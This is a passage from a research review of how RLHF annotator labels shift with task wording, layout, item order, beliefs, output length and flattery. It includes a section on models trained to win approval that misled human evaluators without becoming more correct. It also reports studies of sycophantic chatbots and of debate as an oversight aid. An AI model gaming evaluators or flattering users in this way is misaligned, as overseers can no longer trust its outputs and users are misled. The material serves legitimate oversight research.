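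Different people gave the scores and the choices, so ordinary disagreement between people must account for some of the conflict. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%, so people using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same one. The comparison is rough because two combined answers should match better than one person matches a majority. The format may therefore still have had some effect, but most of the 59% conflict probably has other causes.

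Another result in the paper is better evidence that format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on either scores or choices from an AI system, then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies. People compared these picks with another model's replies. When people judged by choosing, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores by 5.3. When they judged by scoring, training on choices raised it by 4.3 points and training on scores by 5.0. Random disagreement would not favour the method whose format matched the test, so people may reward some qualities when choosing that they don't when scoring. But with only 553 prompts, chance could explain part of the difference.

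In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same 33 people score replies and choose between them, at different times and with the items reshuffled. The 720 pairs of replies came from an Anthropic dataset. A person's scores and choices gave exactly the same result 60% of the time and favoured opposite replies 12% of the time. In the remaining 28%, only one format gave a tie. When two different people both made choices, they matched exactly 59% of the time and favoured opposite replies 19% of the time. Changing the format therefore reduced exact agreement about as much as changing the person did, but led to opposite preferences less often.

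Nobody in this study used the same format twice, and some of the answers would probably have changed even if they had. In the three-day retest of preference labels, people failed to favour the same reply 32% of the time even though the format stayed the same. The tasks differ, but the 40% mismatch across formats is not much higher, so the change of format accounts for little of it.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that annotators strongly disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. However, only two people judged each item in each format, so one unusual answer could make an item look ambiguous. Annotators might also have disagreed on different items if the same format had been repeated.

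### Screen layout and the order of items

In the largest experiment on layout, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to label tweets for hate speech in one of five layouts. All five groups read the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
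|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| One tweet at a time, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| One tweet at a time, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of tweets labeled as hate speech varied by almost 7 percentage points, although the tweets and definitions stayed the same. Both the hate speech and offensive labels were least common when the two questions appeared on one screen. That layout takes the fewest clicks, and someone who has ticked "offensive" may feel finished with the tweet. When people went through all their tweets twice, each label was more common if its question came in the first round. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second round. They also report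 an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

This is the best evidence that a seemingly trivial feature of the task affects labels, because annotators were randomly assigned to large groups. The 7-point difference could arise even if all annotators had a fairly stable idea of hate speech, if the layout changed how readily they applied it to borderline tweets, so it doesn't show that they have no standard.

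Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgments also changed with the order in which they saw items. One annotator, paraphrased in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after scoring several very subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. A person can know exactly what "subjective" means but have no fixed idea of which text deserves 60 out of 100, so they score each text partly by comparing it with its neighbours.

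### What annotators believe about the system

Annotators may also consider what a system will learn from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a system the norms they wanted it to follow.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that labels also depend on how capable people think the system is. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, and the long one is better if it sometimes swerves. Someone who wants the same things from the journey could therefore prefer either road, depending on how well they think the car drives.

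To test this, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of the car driving safely, a video of it crashing into obstacles, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated clips, each showing faster driving in one clip and more cautious driving in the other. All the driving was legal. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time, leaving ties aside. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

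The analysis used 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because the others had failed attention and data-quality checks, and it counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Both filters came after the videos, so they could have undone part of the random assignment if, for example, the crash made some people less confident.

The crash video may also have brought danger to mind without changing what people believed about the car. Participants' written comments were more critical of the car after the video, which supports the belief explanation but doesn't rule out the other. A video of an unrelated human driver crashing would help separate the two explanations. If beliefs explain the result, the labels came from fairly sensible reasoning but depended on an assumption the developer probably never recorded.

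### Talking about experience before labelling

Zaller and Feldman's account implies that labels should change when annotators have different considerations in mind. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested AXLE, a procedure that brings annotators' own experiences to mind before they start. The researchers wrote 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Each of 104 annotators rated ten of the posts for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

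Sixty annotators began the session with a short story about a related dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked each of them about their own life for about five turns and wrote a first-person summary, which they could consult during the labelling. The other 44 annotators skipped these steps.

The average harm rating was 3.12 with AXLE and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029), and 17.3% of ratings were "clearly harmful" with AXLE, compared with 9.5% without. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.066 with AXLE and 0.111 without. Both figures are close to chance, as one would expect for posts that the researchers designed to divide people. Agreement on the immigration posts, however, was slightly higher with AXLE.

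Half of the annotators had relevant experience, such as having moved to the country where they lived, in the case of the immigration posts. They did not rate the posts as significantly more harmful than the other annotators did. So relevant experience often seems to have had little effect on labels until a conversation brought it to mind, which fits Zaller's accessibility axiom. Annotators' written explanations changed too. In a sample of 240, annotators appealed to their own experience, identity or familiarity with how people use such phrases in half of the explanations written after AXLE, compared with a fifth of the others.

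Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings could be a demand effect, in which annotators gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They reply that AXLE made labels more varied, whereas training people towards a shared answer should have made them more alike. This reply is not strong, because people may comply to different degrees. Suppose everyone would have rated a post 3, and half of them add a point to seem sensitive. The average rises to 3.5 and agreement falls. Some annotators do seem to have complied, since two of the 12 AXLE annotators whose explanations the researchers studied closely ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. But ratings of posts about gender did not rise, which is hard to explain by a general wish to find more harm. Demand may therefore account for part of the effect, but probably not all.

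AXLE resembles Zaller and Feldman's stop-and-think probes, which didn't make people's answers more consistent from one interview to the next. Munir and colleagues measured agreement between people, so their result doesn't show whether each annotator became more or less consistent. If annotators hold different considerations, recalling more of them could make each annotator more consistent while reducing agreement between annotators.

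Zaller and Feldman's interviewers asked about the main phrases of the question, whereas AXLE's chatbot steered people towards topics such as class, ethnicity and gender. Of the 12 summaries the researchers checked, 5 contained something the conversation did not support. Some of the considerations may therefore have come from the chatbot.

### Choice blindness

All these experiments change something before the annotator decides. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests whether people notice when, after they decide, the screen shows the opposite choice as theirs.

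Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After ten of the choices, the researchers showed the participant a single reply on a new page, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. Four of these ten replies were actually ones the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other reply or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people link Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then displayed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Language models sorted the written reasons, with manual checks:

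| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong reply | 9.0% |
| Reasons that matched the reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people gave reasons that can't have produced their choice, because the reasons described the reply they had rejected. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that an annotator knows why they chose a reply. Reasons that matched the original choice were more common, so many participants apparently remembered what they had liked, even though they didn't object to the text in front of them.

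The 9% also understates how many people noticed something. Eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others described the swap only in a questionnaire at the end, which makes 20 out of 50. Some of them may have assumed the website had made a mistake or preferred not to argue with whoever was paying them.

Wu treats the result as a challenge to the idea that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states. But the swap came after participants had read both replies and clicked on one. Failing to notice it shows that a person didn't keep track of which text they had picked, and is weak evidence about whether they picked it for a good reason. Someone could compare two similar insurance policies carefully and still not notice if the wrong one came in the post.

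Wu also argues that it makes no difference whether people secretly notice the swap, because a labelling platform records only the label. That would be true if platforms often swapped labels, but they normally record the participant's original click.

According to Wu, people detected 13% of swaps in an earlier experiment with faces, but between a third and a half of the changes when researchers reversed their answers to moral and political questions. The procedures differed, but the gap suggests that people notice more often when they already have a view. The low detection rate for chatbot replies is therefore some evidence that annotators had no settled view of the replies, though they may still have chosen well.

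The original choices are more concerning because they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. This could be because tastes differed, the replies were very similar or people weren't paying attention. Inattentive people would also miss swaps.

Wu suggests measuring test-retest stability in future work. Researchers could show people the same pairs again a few days later, including some for which the researchers had swapped the person's choice. If people returned to their original choices equally often with and without a swap, those choices probably reflected something durable. If they now favoured the reply they had been told they chose, being told so would have changed their preference. Wu cites earlier experiments on faces and political attitudes that found such changes.

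### Shared shifts and scatter

A change to the task can shift the average label by pushing most annotators in the same direction, or scatter labels around much the same average by pushing annotators in different directions. Using more annotators can average out the scatter but not a shared shift.

In the AXLE study, the average harm rating for posts about religion was 3.33 with AXLE and 2.53 without it. The spread was about the same, so annotators' ratings mostly rose together. For posts about gender, the average was 2.88 with AXLE and 2.94 without it, but the ratings were much more spread out with AXLE. The conversations seem to have made some people see more harm in these posts and others less. Munir and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive, because each involved no more than ten posts.

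The developer's choice of item order partly determines how order effects change the scores. If everyone sees a mild text straight after the same extreme one, their scores for the mild text will tend to shift together. If each annotator gets a different random order, the same sensitivity to order makes them disagree. The Estonian annotators worked in random orders, and the researchers suspect that this explains some of the differences between their scores.

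An annotator's standard can also change from one day to another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a stylistic habit in research papers, and "annoying" was one of the labels. One annotator used it for 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. The other annotator's rate hardly changed after the first fifth of the work. When the researchers secretly repeated 80 items, the two annotators kept 67 and 61 of their labels. A change in one person's standard affects all their labels that day, but in a large team such changes become random variation unless something shifts everyone's standard at once.

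Changing the layout in Kern and colleagues' experiment produced shared shifts, and the reworded question and the crash video produced smaller ones. But each person in those experiments saw only one version of the task, and the researchers mainly compared groups, so scatter would have been hard to detect.

To measure both, researchers would have to give the same people both versions, and give a control group the original version twice. Suppose 24 of every 100 people in the control group switch sides, 12 in each direction. If 34 switch after a rewording, 22 towards A and 12 towards B, the new wording has caused a shared shift of 10 points. If 34 switch but 17 go each way, the average label stays the same, and a developer who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

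## Evaluation experiments: outputs that win approval without being better

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and change the outputs, ideally in ways that shouldn't affect which one is better. Zaller's model predicts that this will change annotators' labels too, because the output supplies most of the considerations they have in mind. If so, an AI model trained to win approval could learn to produce outputs that win it without being better.

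### The 2024 experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether outputs can win approval without being better. They trained two small language models to score higher on a stand-in for human judgment, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

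For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. A trial round had already been used to remove careless or inaccurate evaluators from both groups.

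The question-answering model was trained twice, once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies, and once with a task-specific reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
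| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. Laziness doesn't explain the extra errors either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds against 540).

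More evaluators also endorsed wrong answers with 100% confidence and wrong programs with 75% confidence. These figures are hard to interpret because the pay discouraged people from admitting they had no view. A programming evaluator earned $2 for answering "unsure", $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, so a pure guess at full confidence paid $5 on average. Wen and colleagues also counted "unsure" as disapproval, so part of the rise in approval could come from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know.

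The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked programs in a pilot. Human approval correlated at 0.59 with passing those tests and at 0.49 with being correct. So even before anyone trained a model to win approval, approval reflected the part of correctness that people could easily check.

### Was the training realistic?

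Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the original code cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Under those conditions, the language model could still learn to write convincing answers but could hardly learn to write correct ones.

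A re-run of the set-up with the general reward model used complete passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the passages shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy was near chance, so the missing text mattered.

Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is a fair point about the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack most of the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human evaluations. The truncation was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models, but better evidence about evaluators,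 who approved more wrong answers even though they had the whole passage.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' mistakes misled the evaluators far less often. On programming, the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the code worked.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern after RLHF. More than 80% of replies received the top rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. That both rose together doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings. We still don't know whether training a current model on approval would have the effect found in 2024, because the studies from 2026 mostly test which features of finished models' outputs people reward.

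### Length, layout and tone

The best recent test of length is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 51 practising lawyers to judge documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The prompts asked for three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so someone who always chose the longer document would have been right almost every time.

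To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues kept the better document in each pair and generated a new version of the worse one. The new version was longer than the better document by about as much as the original had been shorter. If the better document had 1,000 words and the worse one 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, then judged 300 of the altered ones. They had preferred the better document 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the altered pairs.

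A simple model divides the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q:

- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 points and leaves Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. This assumes that rewriting the worse document changed only its length, which is doubtful. A lawyer may have preferred the new version because the extra 600 words contained useful analysis. However, lawyers chose the better document about as often when the original gap in length was small (64.0%) as when it was very large (65.7%). This fits better with lawyers using a rough rule that longer means more thorough than with them rewarding each extra piece of analysis.

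Larger datasets show the same preference but can't establish its cause. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), with the prompt and model held constant, replies one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings were associated with another 1.93. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that users of a French chatbot arena favour models that format their replies more heavily. It notes that formatting may sway people by itself or may be part of a better answer, and that only an experiment with fixed content could distinguish these explanations. In clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria, so extra length was not a reliable sign of a better answer there.

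The evidence on confident tone is thinner. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cautious wording barely changed ratings (0.05 points), although refusals and disclaimers lowered them by 2.14. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a model's help, and one way of displaying the model's uncertainty lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5. That result doesn't measure approval, so it remains unclear whether annotators prefer the more assertive of two equally good replies.

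### Agreement and flattery

People often rate an AI system more highly when it agrees with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of agreeable, validating replies 9% higher on average. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have got from an even split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may not have been misled, since they may have wanted to feel understood.

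Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with approval across four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement and two others to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and left the fourth with its default behaviour. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default, and rated it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the agreeable versions no higher than the default.

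This is a gap between approval and accuracy in a model that people were using in 2026, but it doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and their instructions changed tone as well as agreement. People may have disliked the accuracy-first version because of its tone rather than its accuracy.

Preference labels favor agreement less strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far replies in three datasets validated the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for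 instance because the user's claim was true.

The datasets differed most when the user's claim was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters in an open arena pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more explicitly about values. The prompts and the mix of people differed too, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, the results make it hard to claim that annotators generally reward flattery.

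### Expertise, time and opposing arguments

In Yang and colleagues' original comparisons, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the better document only 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with up to seven years' experience. If ignorance were the problem, expertise should have helped. Senior lawyers may have been worse judges of these documents, or they may have been less impressed by length, which would have lowered their scores because the better document was nearly always longer. Lawyers who spent longer on their judgments did slightly better (70.8% against 64.9%), but this could also reflect either better judgment or a stronger preference for length, and the time they spent was not randomly assigned.

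*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence about people judging outside their expertise. Its 192 participants answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language before and after a conversation with an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

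Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made people less deferential, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. So extra time for research doesn't necessarily improve judgments.

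Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger benefit from opposing arguments. In their experiments with 507 people, Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges gave an answer, read or took part in the exchange, and answered again. When two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range expected by chance.

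The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started ten points lower, which accounts for about half of the difference between the two changes. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related subtopic after the debate, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, so the advantage probably isn't due to chance. In Zaller's terms, a second debater adds considerations on the other side, which an evaluator who knows little about the subject would struggle to supply alone.

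### Three ways to approve a wrong output

An evaluator might approve a wrong output because they had no prior view, because the output led them to abandon a correct view, or because they had a sound standard but too little time to check the output against it. To distinguish these cases, an experiment needs to record the evaluator's answer before showing them the output and randomly vary the time or tools they have for checking, but experiments seldom do both.

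| Why the evaluator was wrong | Answer recorded beforehand | Effect of more time and better tools |
|---|---|---|
| No prior view and no standard to apply | Close to a guess | Little, because there is nothing to check against |
| The output overrode a correct view | Right, then changed | Uncertain |
| A sound standard they couldn't check | Often a guess | Mistakes become rarer |

Wen and colleagues recorded no earlier answers and kept the time limits fixed, so their design can't separate the three explanations. The details suggest that a lack of time for checking is the most likely one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute, and evaluators had three minutes. The correct answers had come from people without a time limit. The programming evaluators also knew they wanted a program that worked.

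Recchia and colleagues recorded participants' earlier answers, which were only slightly more accurate than chance, so the model can't have overridden many correct views. Most participants had no view of the answer and adopted the model's, which is sensible when the model is usually right. Carro and colleagues' design can also detect overridden views, but neither study shows whether more time would have corrected the remaining mistakes.

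The lawyers who changed their preference when the worse document became longer look most like people constructing an answer from what stood out. But lack of time is a serious alternative explanation. The median comparison took under two minutes, and a lawyer with firm standards for legal work may judge by length instead of reading closely.

Only the evaluator with no prior view and no standard gives a constructed answer in the full sense, because only the considerations of the moment could have decided the label. An evaluator whose correct view is overridden had an opinion to report but was persuaded out of it by reading the output. An evaluator who runs out of time has a settled view of what makes an output good but misjudges whether this one meets it. All three may rely on the same fluent prose or extra length, so their labels can look identical in the data. But a developer could correct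 the time-limited evaluator's mistake with a longer time limit or a better testing tool, without changing what the evaluator wants.

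## What averaging over annotators removes and what it leaves

A reward model learns from many thousands of labels, so a developer can tolerate a lot of error in each one, as long as the errors are random and most annotators don't err in the same direction. Political scientists have had much the same debate about opinion polls.

### The survey debate

Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, argued that the public as a whole has real opinions even if many individuals don't. They collected American polls from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, the national percentages never changed by 6 points or more, about the smallest change that sampling error can't easily explain. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to show fluctuations, and only 31 of those (18%) swung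 significantly in opposite directions within a few years.

Page and Shapiro argue that survey totals reflect more than random answers. Coin tosses would also produce stable totals, but fair coins would split every question evenly, while real totals range from near ties to lopsided majorities. Majority positions on related policies also tend to fit together, as if one reasonably well-informed person held them all, though Page and Shapiro concede that this is hard to quantify. When totals did change, the two could usually point to a war, a recession or something else in the news.

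The stability of Page and Shapiro's poll results is good evidence that random answers cancel out, but much weaker evidence that the totals are right, because a constant bias also produces stable totals. Page and Shapiro compared answers to identical questions, so a loaded word would have pushed every poll in the same direction and not shown up in the trend. For example, far more people refused to "allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, and a pollster who used only one of the two words for forty years would not have detected the effect of the wording.

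In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus traces the optimistic view to two arguments. One is that errors cancel out, an argument Converse himself adopted in 1990. The other is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. When jurors err independently, enlarging the jury makes the majority more likely to reach whichever verdict each juror is more likely to reach. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time on a jury of three and about 98% of the time on a jury of 101. But if the same misleading fact reduces each juror's chance to 40%, the majority on the jury of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

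Althaus doubts that real opinions meet the conditions for either argument, because most people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. Page and Shapiro's logic implies that collective opinion is as sensible on how many missiles deterrence requires as it is on school prayer, which he finds implausible. Althaus tested this in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) by using surveys from 1988 and 1992 to simulate what the public would think if everyone were equally well informed. The real public looked more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others.

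Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, describes a similar exercise for the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared well-informed and less-informed voters who were alike in other ways, and estimated how the less-informed would have voted with full information. According to his original 1996 paper, an individual's chance of voting for a given candidate was off by about 10 percentage points on average, and the national result by about 3. Averaging therefore removed most of the error, but the remainder mostly favoured incumbents and could have decided a close election.

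These simulations assume that uninformed people would come to think like informed people of the same age, income and so on. That may be wrong, since people who choose to follow politics probably differ from others in ways the surveys don't measure. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Page and Shapiro accept that the news often misleads the public, and that certain slants run through most of it. Both sides agree that averaging cancels errors particular to individuals but not errors people share. They disagree about how much of the error is shared.

 

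The shared effect that averaging leaves in place is probably larger for annotators than for survey respondents, because everyone who judges a given pair sees the same confident tone or extra page of text.

### How small a tilt can change the winner

Suppose a share q of annotators hold settled views, and a fraction p of those people favour output A. The rest have no settled view. They split evenly, except for a common tilt d towards A that comes from something like its length. Then:

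A's share of labels = qp + (1 − q)(½ + d)

If 30% of people have fixed views (q = 0.3), as Converse's model implies, and 40% of those people prefer A to B (p = 0.4), then A's share is 0.12 + 0.7 × (0.5 + d), or 0.47 + 0.7d.

Without a tilt, A gets 47% and B still wins. When d is zero, the formula reduces to ½ + q(p − ½), so adding people who choose at random brings the expected result closer to even but never changes which side it favours. But B's lead becomes hard to detect. A majority of three annotators would pick B only 54% of the time, and a developer would need about 750 annotators to get the right majority 95% of the time. Reward models partly avoid this problem by pooling many similar pairs, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the score gap they learn still shrinks, from 0.41 with only the settled annotators to 0.12 with everyone.

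A overtakes B when 0.7d exceeds 0.03, which requires a tilt d of more than about 4.3 points. In general, the tilt must exceed q(½ − p)/(1 − q).

| Share with settled views | Tilt that reverses a settled 60–40 preference (points) | Tilt that reverses a settled 80–20 preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 70% | 23.3 | No tilt is large enough |

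Tilts of a few points are easy to produce. Changing the screen layout moved the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by almost 7 points in Kern and colleagues' experiment, and length seemed to be worth about 13 points to the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Those figures cover all annotators, so the tilt among people without settled views may have been larger. The formula also assumes that settled annotators don't tilt at all, but Krosnick and Schuman found that people with strong opinions were about as sensitive to wording as everyone else. If everybody tilts equally, 3 points are enough to reverse the 47–53 result.

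A tilt can push the total towards the better output, as it does when a clear explanation or a correct sum attracts undecided annotators.

### Training a reward model on flipped labels

Wu measured how much random error in the training labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50% of 160,800 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels. The models had either 86 million or 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards.

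Wu measured accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the chosen reply higher, and the reward margin, which is how much higher it scores that reply on average. The margin fell by half when Wu flipped 16.3% of labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed at low flip rates. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%.

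The formula for coin tossers explains most of this. If a share π of labels favours A and a developer flips a random fraction s of them, A's new share is ½ + (1 − 2s)(π − ½). This is the earlier formula with no tilt and with 1 − 2s in place of q. Flipping 16.3% of labels is therefore like replacing about a third of them with coin tosses, and flipping 32.6% is like replacing about two thirds. On a close pair, the score gap should halve when around 25% of labels are flipped, which lies between Wu's two figures. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gap shrinks. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the original choices, so the design itself explains why the reward models did no better than chance.

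Wu is partly right that steady accuracy is a danger, because a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice the damage. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model changed its preferred reply on 11% of the test pairs, although some of those changes would probably appear after any retraining. Random flips also raised the correlation between length and score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. A reward model may therefore rely more on crude shortcuts such as length when its labels are noisy, which can turn random error among annotators into a consistent bias in the scores.

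The original labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time. Wu takes this to imply existing noise of 10 to 15%, which seems low. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels would be wrong, and if both groups erred independently at the same rate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be a difference in taste.

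Wu also flipped 30% of labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the pairs with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If this holds up, it is worrying, because annotators are most likely to construct an answer on close pairs. The result is surprising, since one would expect a wrong label on a clear-cut pair to do more harm by contradicting a stronger pattern in the rest of the data. It needs repeating on another dataset.

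Wu flipped labels at random or by how close the pair was, never consistently towards one kind of reply, such as the longer one. The experiment therefore supports the view that reward models can tolerate many scattered errors, but it doesn't show what an equally large bias shared by annotators would do. A shared bias could also be harder to detect in practice, because developers usually test a reward model on labels from the same pool of annotators, and a model that has learned their bias towards long replies will predict those labels better.

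### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that statisticians already have the tools for this. A developer can give each annotator a reliability parameter k, so that the probability of choosing A becomes σ(k(r_A − r_B)). If an annotator guesses, k will be near zero and their labels will hardly count. Other extensions allow some items to be noisier than others. On this view, an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts simply has a weak preference for A, which the model can learn.

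Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading for many constructed preferences. But they reply that a single noise model would obscure the difference between a label with no information about the annotator's values and one that is informative only for a particular wording. They add that ordinary noise models don't predict that inconsistency will lean towards permissive harm ratings, though the ceiling of the scale may explain part of that pattern.

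There is a stronger reply, which concerns what labels can reveal even in principle. Suppose annotators tend to choose the longer reply. One model explains this by giving longer replies higher scores. Another gives them no credit and adds a separate term for annotators' bias towards length:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + t × difference in length)

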